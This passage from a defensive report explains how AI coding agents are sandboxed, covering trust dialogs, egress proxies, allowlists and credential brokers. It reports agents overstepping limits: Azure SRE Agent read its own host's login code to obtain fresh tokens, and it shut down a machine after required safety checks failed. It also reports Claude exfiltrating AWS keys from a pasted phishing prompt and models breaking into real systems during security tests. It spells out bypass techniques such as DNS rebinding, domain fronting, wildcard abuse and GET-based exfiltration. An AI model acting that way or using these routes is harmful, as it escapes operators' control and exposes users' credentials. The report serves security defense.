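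The boundary around the agent's code doesn't restrict what these servers do, just as it didn't restrict the bookkeeping connector in the accounts example. An agent that can't delete the owner's tax returns from inside the virtual machine could still delete them by calling a server's file-deletion tool, unless a permission rule blocks the call.

Anthropic treats local servers like any other program the user chooses to install, and lets administrators disable them. A user can inspect a local server's code and keep a fixed version. A remote server can't touch the user's disk directly, but its operator can change how it behaves after the user approves it.

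A user can put local servers behind the same boundary by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, or by starting it through Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire process. However, a server inside the boundary may lose access to the program it was meant to control.

### Code that ran before the trust dialog

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that project code could run before the developer agreed. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could contain commands.

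In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three Claude Code flaws they found for the security company Check Point. One involved hooks, commands that run automatically at set points in a session. In their test, a hook ran as soon as they accepted the trust dialog. The dialog had suggested that Claude Code would ask permission before executing files, so a developer could accept it without expecting anything to run. The other two flaws let a project start a program of its own, or have the developer's Anthropic API key sent to an attacker's server, before the developer had answered the dialog.

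The sandbox couldn't stop any of this because it covers only the shell commands that Claude runs during a session. Running all of Claude Code in a container would have prevented the project's code from reaching files outside the container, but might not have protected the API key.

Anthropic fixed the three flaws 19 to 61 days after Donenfeld and Vanunu reported them. It gave the trust dialog a clearer warning, and Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it starts a project's MCP servers or sends anything over the network. Anthropic advises other developers not to read or run a project's configuration until the user has accepted the dialog.

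The advice is hard to follow everywhere because many ordinary start-up steps depend on the project folder. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how just checking a package manager's version could run a project's code before the dialog appeared. OSV's public advisory *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (March 2026) records that Claude Code read a project's settings before deciding whether to show the dialog. Anthropic has fixed the first of these flaws too.

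The fixes also leave the developer with a difficult decision. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that in both Codex and Claude Code, accepting the dialog could still let a project's code run before the developer had typed a request. Codex asks for a second approval before it runs a new or changed hook, but Datadog's researchers got code to run by other means. Acceptance can also last too long. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all by design extend a user's trust in a folder to later changes.

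Few developers could check every file that might run. Datadog's researchers recommend opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials, which protects developers even if they answer the dialog wrongly.

### What security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor running programs and file activity for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Claude's commands ran. The hypervisor that isolated those commands from the host also hid them from the EDR software, which could detect the virtual machine only as a single process.

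As a partial substitute, Anthropic lets administrators export a log of Cowork's events to their own monitoring system, though it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The export leaves out prompt text, Claude's responses and tool inputs unless an administrator turns them on, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets companies retrieve records of how employees use Claude, didn't include Cowork activity in June 2026 but did by October. EDR software still can't monitor activity inside a local virtual machine, and it can't monitor cloud sessions because they don't run on the company's computers.

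A process sandbox is easier to monitor because its commands run as ordinary processes on the host, where existing security software can watch them. A company choosing between the two has to decide whether it would rather make an escape harder or see more of what the agent does.

### What isolation costs and who needs more of it

A virtual machine uses more of the computer's resources than the other boundaries do. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac had four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk image. That is half the memory of an 8 GB laptop. Virtualisation also adds some delay, but NVIDIA considers it modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for the model.

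Stronger boundaries also take more effort to set up. Anthropic rates the effort as minimal for Claude Code's sandbox on macOS, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine.

Some tools don't work inside a sandbox, and this may weaken security more than either of these drawbacks. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most database drivers. On macOS, developers who connect to their code repository over SSH, a common secure login method, can't fetch or push code from inside the sandbox. The usual fix is to exclude the affected tool, so that it runs with the user's full access. A developer who excludes several tools could end up with a sandbox that covers only the least risky commands.

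Anthropic's rule for choosing among these designs is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise. For example, an agent might propose this command:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

An agent might ask to run a command that deletes every file whose name ends in `.tmp` in the current folder and all the folders below it. A developer can work out what the command does and may know whether the project needs those files. An accountant using Cowork probably can't, so asking for approval would shift responsibility to the accountant without adding protection. A fixed boundary makes more sense for that user.

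The rule is less convincing as a reason to give developers weaker isolation. In the experiment with 1,053 professional testers, 86.4% approved a clearly dangerous command, so people who can read a command won't necessarily stop it. A better reason for the lighter sandbox is that developers need their own tools and can often restore damaged code from version control. But neither protects against a command that reads a private key and sends it elsewhere.

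Anthropic tells users who turn off permission checks to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, because the sandbox for shell commands leaves too much outside it. In *Sandboxing and AI* (2026), Ashley Kingscote, a security engineer who writes as akingscote, thinks off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's machine. For testing agents' hacking abilities, he recommends several nested layers of isolation with monitoring throughout.

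Even nested layers of isolation don't restrict the access that a user grants on purpose. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* warns that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". If a user has given the agent access to bank statements and an email account, it can email the statements to an attacker without breaking out of any layer.

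## Network allowlists

An agent has to read some files to be useful, and with an open network it can send anything it reads to anyone. Under Claude Code's default settings, sandboxed commands can read the user's private login keys, so only the network limits stop a hijacked command from sending those keys to an attacker.

Network limits depend on file limits, because a command that can edit startup files or Claude Code's settings can make code run later outside the sandbox, with the user's ordinary network access. Claude Code has a setting that turns off file isolation but keeps the network limits. Anthropic advises using it only when the user trusts the commands being run not to widen their own access.

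Egress controls and file limits also work when a request doesn't look suspicious. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic concluded that only these two limits would have worked, because the instructions came from a legitimate user.

### One request, from the sandbox to the registry

Suppose a developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and asks the agent to add a calendar to a website. The agent runs `npm install` to download a library from the npm registry, a public collection of JavaScript packages.

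1. The command has no direct route to the internet. On Linux it runs with a private set of network connections, none of which leads outside. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the egress proxy.
2. Claude Code gives the command the proxy's address through environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. The npm program reads them and asks the proxy to connect it to `registry.npmjs.org`.
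3. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, compares that name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, Claude Code asks for a decision or refuses, depending on the settings.
4. The proxy looks up the numerical address behind the name. If the name leads only to local addresses, such as the developer's own machine, the proxy refuses the connection even though the name is allowed.
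5. Otherwise the proxy connects to the registry and passes data in both directions.

A program that ignores the environment variables can't reach the network, because the proxy is the only route out. This is why most database drivers don't work inside this sandbox, even when the database's address is on the allowlist. The `ping` command also fails, which closes the leak in the earlier version of Claude Code that let `ping` run without asking for approval.

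The check in step 4 protects services that trust anything on the same machine. On a rented cloud server, for example, programs can often get credentials for the cloud account from the local address 169.254.169.254. An attacker who controlled an allowed name could point it at that address. Codex's proxy has a similar check and also blocks private company networks by default, while Claude Code's proxy lets an allowed internal name through.

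OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that Codex's check can't fully prevent DNS rebinding. In this attack, the attacker's name server returns a harmless address when the proxy checks the name and a local one when the proxy connects. To rule this out, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it checked.

Looking up a domain name can also leak data. If a command looks up `password123.attacker.example`, the query carries the password to the attacker's name server. NVIDIA recommends letting sandboxed programs use only designated, trusted name servers. This helps only if those servers refuse or at least record lookups of unfamiliar names, because an ordinary name server would pass the query along. Claude Code's proxy avoids most of this problem by checking a name against the allowlist before looking it up.

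Some of an agent's traffic never reaches the proxy. Claude Code's allowlist doesn't limit its built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that remote MCP servers connect from OpenAI's service, so an egress proxy around the developer's environment can't block those connections.

### Filtering by domain or by request

Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts everything between the program and the website. To send an HTTPS request through a proxy, a program tells the proxy which domain it wants and then sets up an encrypted connection to the website through the proxy. Unless the proxy decrypts that connection, it can't read anything sent over it.

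Suppose an agent posts a comment to a project on GitHub through `api.github.com`. The two kinds of proxy have different information to work with:

| Part of the request | Proxy that doesn't decrypt | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain (`api.github.com`) | Readable | Readable |
| Method (`POST`, which sends data) | Hidden | Readable |
| Path (which project, which page) | Hidden | Readable |
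| Headers (including any credential) | Hidden | Readable |
| The comment itself | Hidden | Readable |

By default, the proxies in Claude Code and Codex don't decrypt traffic, so they can only allow or refuse whole domains. They also have to rely on the domain name the program supplies. In domain fronting, a program requests an allowed website and then, inside the encrypted connection, requests a different one that uses the same delivery network. Anthropic acknowledges that code in its sandbox could reach unlisted sites this way.

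To decrypt traffic, the proxy has to impersonate the website. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes how Codex's proxy intercepts the connection request and generates its own certificate. The program making the request accepts this certificate if it trusts the private certificate authority that signed it. The proxy can then read the request, apply its rules and open a second encrypted connection to the real site.

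OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* documentation gives an example rule for `api.github.com`. The rule matches `POST` or `PUT` requests that have a path beginning with `/repos/openai/` and carry a certain version header. Once a domain has a rule like this, the proxy refuses any request to that domain that doesn't match a rule. With only this rule, the agent could change OpenAI's projects through that domain but couldn't read them, so the operator would need a second rule to allow reading. The rules can't yet test the contents of a request, so they wouldn't distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a password.

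Decryption requires every program in the sandbox to trust the new certificate authority, but some programs keep their own lists of authorities or accept only one particular certificate. Anthropic notes that GitHub's command-line tool and other tools written in Go may fail certificate checks in its macOS sandbox. To use them with a decrypting proxy, the developer has to turn on the `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` setting. The alternative is to run them outside the sandbox, where the proxy doesn't restrict them.

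The proxy also becomes a more valuable target, because passwords and source code pass through it in readable form. Codex keeps the certificate authority's private key in a folder on the user's machine. Anyone who copied the key and could intercept the user's traffic could impersonate any website to the programs that trust that authority. Codex's commands can read files almost anywhere by default, so an operator who turns on decryption should check that they can't read the key.

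Decrypting traffic adds little for a server that only the company can use. It is more useful for a service such as GitHub, where the company's projects share a domain with strangers' projects.

### What Claude Code and Codex allow

Both companies start from refusal, but they differ in what happens next:

| Setting | Network access for the agent's commands | Destination that isn't on the list |
|---|---|---|
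| Claude Code with its sandbox on | An allowlist that starts empty | Asks the user, or a model in auto mode |
| Codex on the user's computer | None | Asks before running a command that needs the network |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | Full access during setup, none while the agent works | Refuses |
| Codex as OpenAI's own staff use it | A managed allowlist | Asks for approval |

A user can undo these defaults with a single setting. In Codex, one setting gives commands network access and another applies the allowlist, so turning on only the first gives commands unrestricted internet access. In Claude Code, turning off permission checks also lets sandboxed commands reach unlisted domains, unless the allowlist is set to strict. A strict allowlist blocks unlisted domains without prompting the user, whatever the permission mode.

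#### Approval for unfamiliar domains

OpenAI (2026) published part of the configuration it uses internally. The configuration allows Microsoft's login page and any subdomain of `openai.com`, and it blocks `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. Codex needs approval to access domains it doesn't recognise. NVIDIA recommends a similar arrangement, with a company-wide list of blocked domains that employees can't override.

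A domain name is easier to read than a shell command, but it reveals less about what will happen. A developer who approves `github.com` can't tell from the name whether the command will download a library or upload the company's code. Prompts about domains could also cause the same fatigue as other prompts if an agent visits many sites.

In Claude Code, a plain "yes" allows the domain for the rest of the session. Choosing "don't ask again" saves a permanent rule, which also lets the agent's web-fetching tool visit that domain. Conversely, a saved rule that lets the agent read pages on a documentation site also lets sandboxed commands connect to that site and send it data, which a user who meant to permit reading may not expect.

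Auto mode grants narrower access. The agent lists the domains a command needs, and the automated reviewer checks them together with the command. If the reviewer approves, the proxy opens those domains only while that command runs. This limits how long a mistaken approval lasts, though a single upload may take less than a second.

#### Internet access during setup only

A cloud task in Codex begins with a setup script that installs the project's dependencies with full internet access. The agent then works offline, unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment. While offline, the agent's commands cannot send anything out, even if it reads a file containing planted instructions.

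Allowing network access only during setup works well when the developer knows in advance what the project needs. If the agent needs another library partway through the task, it can't download one. A malicious package could also run code during setup, while the network is still open.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists three preset allowlists for users who want the agent to have internet access: an empty list to fill in, a list of 71 domains that software projects commonly need, and no restrictions. The security company PromptArmor, in *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026), rates these medium, high and critical risk, respectively. It recommends keeping access off where possible, and otherwise starting from the empty list and using a separate environment for each kind of work.

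Attackers can also use a public preset to learn which domains many users will have allowed. GitHub has a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Copilot. It always allows the addresses Copilot needs to work with GitHub, and by default it adds a recommended list for downloading dependencies. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub posts a warning on the proposed code change, so the reviewer learns that the agent tried to reach an address that wasn't allowed.

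#### Narrow names and wildcards

Allowlists often accept wildcards. In Codex's local settings, `*.example.com` covers every subdomain of `example.com` but not `example.com` itself, and `**.example.com` covers both. If one entry allows a domain and another denies it, the domain is blocked.

A wildcard is dangerous when strangers can register names under the domain. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the example of `*.amazonaws.com`, which a developer might add to reach one storage folder on Amazon's cloud. Any Amazon customer can create a folder there, so `attacker.s3.amazonaws.com` would also match. Codex's preset of 71 domains includes `azure.com`, the parent domain for machines that Microsoft's cloud customers rent. PromptArmor reports that researcher Johann Rehberger used that entry to get data out of Codex, and that the attack still worked in May 2026.

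Even an exact domain name can be a poor choice for an allowlist. OpenAI's *Permissions* points out that domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. This matters most for sites where anyone can open an account.

#### Read-only methods

Codex can also restrict requests to `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, the methods that programs normally use to read from a website. This blocks ordinary uploads, which use `POST` or `PUT`. The local proxy must decrypt HTTPS traffic to apply this rule. If it doesn't, it blocks all HTTPS connections in this mode.

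A `GET` request can still carry data in its address, as the invisible image in the ChatGPT attack did. PromptArmor describes a version in which an attacker can construct a Google Forms address that fills in a form with the stolen text. The method restriction stops a script that uploads a whole folder in the usual way, but it may not stop one that sends a short password.

#### Cached web search

Codex's web search is a separate tool that users can leave on while commands have no network access. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI allows its own staff to use only this cached mode.

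An attacker who edits a page today therefore can't be sure that the agent will read the new version. The search also sends no request to the attacker's server, so a hijacked agent can't leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it asks for. The index can still include planted instructions, and OpenAI advises users to treat search results as untrusted. When a user gives Codex full access to the machine, web search switches to live results by default.

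### An allowlist for one project

Suppose the firm that owns the website keeps its code on GitHub in a project called `acme/shop`, and the site uses packages from npm. The agent needs one package registry and one code host. In Codex's local configuration, the developer could write:

```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "registry.npmjs.org" = "allow", "github.com" = "allow" }
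```

The first setting gives commands network access and the rest limits it to two domains. Without decryption, the proxy would treat some likely requests as follows:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Download a library from `registry.npmjs.org` | Forwarded |
| Copy the firm's project from `github.com` | Forwarded |
| Open a library's information page on `www.npmjs.com` | Refused |
| Download a single file from `raw.githubusercontent.com` | Refused |
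| Upload a file to `attacker.example` | Refused |
| Publish a new package to `registry.npmjs.org` | Forwarded |
| Send code to a stranger's project on `github.com` | Forwarded |

Two of the refusals could interrupt legitimate work. Some packages download an extra component from another site during installation, and those downloads would fail until the developer added that site. OpenAI says finding the right domains can take some trial and error. When a download fails, the developer should add the exact domain rather than a wildcard such as `*.githubusercontent.com`, which would also let the agent fetch files that any GitHub user has published.

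The requests in the last two rows are more serious, because either could carry the firm's code to an attacker who gave the agent a login. A decrypting proxy could block both. Downloading a package from npm uses `GET`, while publishing one uses `PUT`, so a rule that allows only `GET` would stop the agent from publishing.

The same rule would break GitHub, because Git, the program that copies the project, uses `POST` for downloads as well as uploads. The path does distinguish them. Git sends its download request to a path ending in `git-upload-pack` and its upload request to one ending in `git-receive-pack` (the names describe what the server does). The developer could therefore allow two kinds of request to `github.com`:

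- `GET` requests beginning with `/acme/shop.git/info/refs`, which Git uses to find out what the project contains
- `POST` requests beginning with `/acme/shop.git/git-upload-pack`, which Git uses to download it

The agent could then download the firm's project but couldn't upload to it or to anyone else's. A person could review the finished code and upload it from outside the sandbox. These rules take more work to set up than a list of two domains, and they may break if GitHub or npm changes how its service works. If the project's code is already public and the sandbox contains nothing else worth stealing, the simpler list is probably enough.

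### Why home-made proxies fail

Anthropic's custom egress proxy, which filtered network traffic, failed in what the company calls its most consequential incident. Anthropic repeats an old lesson about such software: "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself".

A proxy's main job is to compare a name with a list. This is harder than it looks because one destination can be written in many ways, and the proxy has to interpret each one the same way as the software that makes the connection. For example, `::1:443` could be a complete IPv6 address or the address `::1` followed by port 443. Claude Code blocks both readings when such an entry is in a denylist, and drops the entry from an allowlist if it can't settle on a safe reading.

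The rules also have to cover what happens after a name matches the allowlist. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to, including a local one. Claude Code is widely used and outsiders can inspect its sandbox code, yet it had this gap, so a small company's private proxy could easily have similar ones that nobody has found.

Companies can replace Claude Code's proxy with their own, for example to decrypt traffic or keep detailed logs. Their proxy then has to do all the filtering, because Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check no longer apply to traffic that goes through it. Claude Code uses two proxy ports for different kinds of traffic. If a company replaces the proxy on only one, a sandboxed command can still use either port, so it can reach anything that either proxy allows.

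It is safer to keep the built-in proxy and route its traffic through the company's existing proxy, so that each request has to pass both. Claude Code supports this setup. OpenAI also recommends a firewall beneath the proxy when an attacker might control DNS servers. Firewalls commonly filter by IP address, but websites change their addresses and often share them with other sites. The firewall's list therefore needs regular updating and may allow access to other sites at the same address.

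### Testing from inside the sandbox

A configuration file shows what the operator intended, and only a test from inside the sandbox shows whether the limits work. For the website project, the developer could have the agent's sandbox run five commands:

1. Download a package from `registry.npmjs.org`. This should succeed.
2. Open an unlisted website. The proxy should refuse, usually with the error code 403.
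3. Open the same website after removing the environment variables that point to the proxy. This should fail with a network error.
4. Look up an unlisted domain name without using the proxy. This should fail.
5. Open the local address 169.254.169.254. This should fail too.

The third test matters most because the second can pass even if the sandbox has a direct route to the internet. A well-behaved program uses the proxy when told to, but malicious code would bypass the proxy and use the direct route.

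The developer must also make sure that commands run in the sandbox. In Claude Code, commands that the user types at the shell prompt usually run outside it, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the tests and to decline any offer to retry them outside the sandbox. Codex has a command that runs any other command in its sandbox.

Telling an agent that it is offline does not replace testing whether its environment is cut off from the internet. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

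NVIDIA recommends repeating such checks regularly. A new tool, an added domain or a software update can open a route that was closed during earlier tests. Logs help between tests. Codex can log each connection that its proxy allows or refuses, and OpenAI uses these logs to find where its own restrictions need adjusting. The logs leave out full web addresses, so they can show that an agent connected to `github.com` but not which project it reached.

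## Keeping the user's credentials away from the agent

A network allowlist limits where an agent can send a password. An agent that never receives the password can't send it anywhere, but withholding it is hard because many ordinary tasks, such as pushing code or restarting a server, require a login.

### Where agents come across secrets

An agent running on a developer's laptop could find credentials in at least five places:

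- Environment variables. Many programs get their API keys from these settings, and a command usually inherits them from the program that started it.
- Configuration files. A project's settings file may contain the password to its database. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, notes that keys also sit unprotected in logs and markdown notes.
- Cloud credential files. Amazon's command-line tool can keep its login keys in `~/.aws/credentials`, an ordinary text file in the user's home folder.
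- Logged-in tools. If the developer has logged in to GitHub's command-line tool, the agent can run it with the developer's rights without ever seeing the token.
- Pasted text. A developer who pastes a key into the chat to fix a login error adds it to the prompt, which the host sends to the model's provider again at each later step.

Agents also make new copies of the secrets they find. Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026) describes a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. During one investigation, the agent found a credential in a customer's code. It copied the credential into its report and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it, leaving the secret in two more places where nobody would think to look for it.

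If an agent can read a secret, planted instructions can lead it to send that secret to an attacker, because reading files and making web requests are both ordinary steps in its work. NIST points out that static API keys and bearer tokens work for anyone who has a copy. A thief can use a stolen key to access whatever it opens until it expires or someone revokes it.

An allowlist doesn't fully solve this, because the agent often needs to reach the same services that a thief would use. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, includes the wildcard `*.amazonaws.com`, which would also match an attacker's storage folder.

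### The phishing exercise

An attacker may need little more than a prompt that a user is willing to paste in. In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, an employee pasted in a colleague's prompt that looked like routine setup, and Claude sent the employee's Amazon credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate for that prompt could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. Other prompts might work more or less often.

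A permission prompt would have been of little use, because the employee answering it would have been the one who had just pasted in the instructions. They trusted the sender and had already decided to run the task.

The model had little reason to object either, since the request came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same, though a careful contractor might well ask why a setup step sends login keys to a stranger.

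Either of two limits outside the model would have stopped the attack, but Claude Code's usual settings may not be strict enough:

- A file limit that hides the `.aws` folder would have left Claude with nothing to send. The developer would have had to list that folder in advance and add a permission rule for Claude's built-in file reader, which the sandbox doesn't cover.
- A network limit would have blocked the upload to an unlisted address. Unless the allowlist is strict, however, the sandbox in manual mode asks the user, and this user might have said yes.

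Blocking the agent from reading certain files protects only the files that someone remembered to list. A network allowlist covers every secret on the machine, but the agent can still send those secrets to any allowed destination.

The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. When Anthropic's staff shared it on Slack for discussion, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would alert them if an agent picked up the message.

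### How a credential broker works

Hiding the credential file works if the task doesn't need the credential. If the task does need it, the operator can use a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that holds the real secret and adds it to approved requests. Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, has a broker for GitHub.

Suppose a developer asks it to fix the calendar in `acme/shop` and push the result to a branch called `fix-calendar`. Anthropic described the process in October 2025:

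1. The virtual machine starts with a copy of the project and a limited credential. Git uses this credential to log in to the broker, not to GitHub.
2. Claude corrects the code and runs `git push`. The request goes to the broker, which runs outside the virtual machine.
3. The broker verifies the limited credential.
4. The broker inspects the request itself, for example to confirm that the push goes only to `fix-calendar`.
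5. If the request passes, the broker attaches the developer's real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub.

Malicious code in the virtual machine could search every file and variable without finding the GitHub token.

The branch check in step 4 no longer applies. Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, part of the current documentation, states that the broker doesn't limit which branches a push can update. The broker still blocks branch deletions, pushes of tags (labels that mark particular versions), and GitHub API requests for projects that the developer hasn't attached to the session. A developer who wants to keep the agent off the main branch has to create a protection rule on GitHub, which can also cover pushes that don't go through the broker.

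Some tools don't work with the broker. A script that looks for the GitHub token finds only the placeholder text `proxy-injected`, and fails if it uses it as a token. The developer can supply a real token through an environment variable, but then any command the agent runs can read it. The broker also rejects requests to GitHub's GraphQL interface, which commands such as `gh pr` use. This may be because all GraphQL requests go to one address, making it harder for a proxy to tell which project a request concerns.

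Anthropic offers a similar service for other companies' APIs. The user stores a key and lists the websites that should receive it, and a proxy adds the key to matching requests after they leave the virtual machine. The key works in every session that uses the same environment, no matter who started the session. If a company shares an environment among 50 employees, all 50 can have their agents use the key, so it should grant only the permissions that all of them should have.

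Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the same approach for agents on a developer's own computer. A proxy outside the sandbox puts the real key into each request, and the sandbox contains only a placeholder.

Storing a key in a secrets manager, a program that keeps secrets encrypted, doesn't by itself keep the key away from the agent. OpenAI warns that if the operator then copies the key into the agent's environment, the agent's code can read it. For agents that run in a customer's own environment, OpenAI uses two keys. The more powerful key stays outside that environment. The agent's code can read the other key, which only permits connecting an environment.

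The login software also has to stay out of the agent's reach. In an early test of Azure SRE Agent, with no attacker involved, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of its own host program, worked out how the login procedure worked and asked a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the new tokens to disk, including one for obtaining more tokens. Microsoft now runs the host program and the agent's code on separate systems, so the agent can't read or change the software that issues credentials.

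### Session tokens, keyrings and one-use handles

Other products divide the secret from the agent in different places:

| Product | What the agent's commands can find | Where the real credential stays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web | A limited credential for the broker | Anthropic's servers |
| Cowork on the user's computer | A token for one session | The computer's keychain |
| Codex as OpenAI's staff use it | Any other secrets in readable files | The computer's keyring |
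| Azure SRE Agent | A handle that works once | A service outside the virtual machine |

Cowork's original design leaves the user's credentials in the operating system's encrypted password store (the keychain or keyring) and gives the virtual machine a session token with reduced rights. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's login. This protection depends on the virtual machine, so the escape that Accomplish AI found in July could have defeated it.

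OpenAI keeps its employees' Codex logins and the logins Codex uses for MCP servers in the keyring. This keeps them out of plain text files, but it doesn't protect a password in a project's settings file. Depending on the operating system, another program running as the same user may also be able to request a secret while the keyring is unlocked.

OpenAI also makes its employees log in to Codex through ChatGPT and allows them to use only the company's own workspace. An employee can't use Codex through a personal account, where the company's controls and activity logs wouldn't apply. This restriction covers only the login to Codex, so a command the agent runs can still use an AWS key it finds.

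Microsoft's design is the strictest of the four on paper. Its rule is that the sandbox "can use credentials, but it can’t possess them". When a tool such as Git asks for a login, it receives a handle, a meaningless string that only Microsoft's proxy can exchange for a real credential. The proxy accepts the handle only for:

- the tool call that requested it
- the destination approved for that call
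- the approved operation, such as pushing one branch
- a single request

A thief who copied the handle could therefore do very little with it. Git and the other tools need no changes, because they request credentials in the usual way.

Even so, a permitted command can return a secret in its output. For example, a command that describes a database may print the password for connecting to it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model sees them, though it can remove only those it recognises. The company also says it recently closed a gap that let the agent use one tool to perform an action its controls had blocked through another.

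### An administrator key and a one-hour token

Even with a good broker, some secrets will leak, so the rights attached to each credential matter. Suppose the firm that owns `acme/shop` has 40 projects on GitHub. It could give the agent an administrator key that never expires, or a token that works only for `acme/shop` and expires after an hour.

| | Administrator key | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
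| Read code | All 40 projects | `acme/shop` |
| Change code | All 40 projects | `acme/shop` |
| Delete projects and add users | Yes | No |
| Works until | Someone revokes it | The hour ends |
| Works from | Any computer | Any computer, unless the service ties it to one holder |

If a thief copies the administrator key and the firm takes 30 days to notice, the thief has 720 hours of access to 40 projects, or 28,800 project-hours. Stealing the token gives the thief at most one project-hour, and about half that on average if the theft happens at a random moment in the token's life.

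These figures measure access, and damage doesn't fall in the same proportion. Copying a project may take only seconds, so if `acme/shop` is the firm's most valuable code, an hour is more than long enough to steal it. The limit to one project protects the other 39 however fast the thief works. The time limit does more to prevent slower harm, such as watching new code arrive for weeks or returning to delete it. It also means that tokens left in an old log have expired by the time anyone finds them.

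A short token lifetime also gives little protection if the agent holds the secret used to renew the token. An eight-hour task requires eight one-hour tokens. If the virtual machine contains a refresh token, a longer-lived secret for obtaining new ones, a thief can steal it and keep getting access after the first hour. In Microsoft's GitHub incident, the agent had saved a refresh token. A broker can instead renew the tokens outside the virtual machine.

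The case in the last row of the table needs a separate safeguard, because an ordinary one-hour token works from anywhere until it expires. NIST recommends methods such as DPoP, which require the program to sign each request with a private key that matches the token. A thief with only the token can't use it. But if the private key is in the same sandbox, malicious code might copy both, or use the key without copying it.

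In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

### Harm without theft

A broker can stop an attacker from stealing a secret, but a hijacked agent can still use the access the secret provides while the session lasts. In the `acme/shop` example, the agent could push a hidden flaw to any unprotected branch. The broker would attach the real token, because a malicious push looks like any other. The flaw would stay in the code until someone found it, even if the token expired an hour later.

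Access to one service can also let an agent trigger actions in another. Claude Code on the web can reply to reviewers' comments on GitHub under the developer's account. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* warns that some companies use software that reacts to such comments, for example by changing their live servers. If a comment can start a deployment, an agent with permission to comment can start one without holding a credential for the servers.

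An agent can take an unsafe action without an attacker being involved. Microsoft told Azure SRE Agent to shut down certain virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case where a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway. Its permissions allowed the shutdown, so even a perfect broker would have let the request through.

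Operators therefore still need the narrow permissions and reviews they would use without a broker. Microsoft lets its agent read data freely, requires a person to approve each change and blocks deletions. The shutdown happened through a route that this policy didn't cover. The company is now developing an automated reviewer that checks the operation, its target and whether the evidence is up to date. It says this is the least settled part of its design.

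### Whose name the agent acts under

The credential that a broker adds to each request can be the developer's, so that GitHub treats the agent as the developer, or it can belong to the agent. Anthropic calls the choice an open question and suggests that the answer may be a blend of the two.

An agent that acts as the user needs no new account and can't do anything the user couldn't. But it may inherit far more access than its task requires, and the logs may not show whether the person or the agent acted. Anthropic partly deals with the attribution problem by labelling Claude's GitHub replies as coming from Claude Code. The label helps human readers, but GitHub still treats the reply as the developer's.

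An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions than its users, and the company can disable it without locking anyone out. But when several people share the agent, some may be able to use it to do things they aren't permitted to do themselves. For example, if the agent is allowed to edit all 40 of the company's projects and a new employee is allowed to edit only three, the employee could change the other 37 by asking the agent. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

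The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a more serious example, in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

One solution is to apply both sets of permissions:

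allowed actions = (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the user may do)

When an agent works on a user's behalf, it can take an action only if both its own permissions and the user's allow it. For example, if a new employee and the agent have access to three projects in common, the employee can use the agent on those three. The agent would refuse a request from the firm's owner to delete a project unless its own permissions included deletion. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes this arrangement for the company's coding agent.

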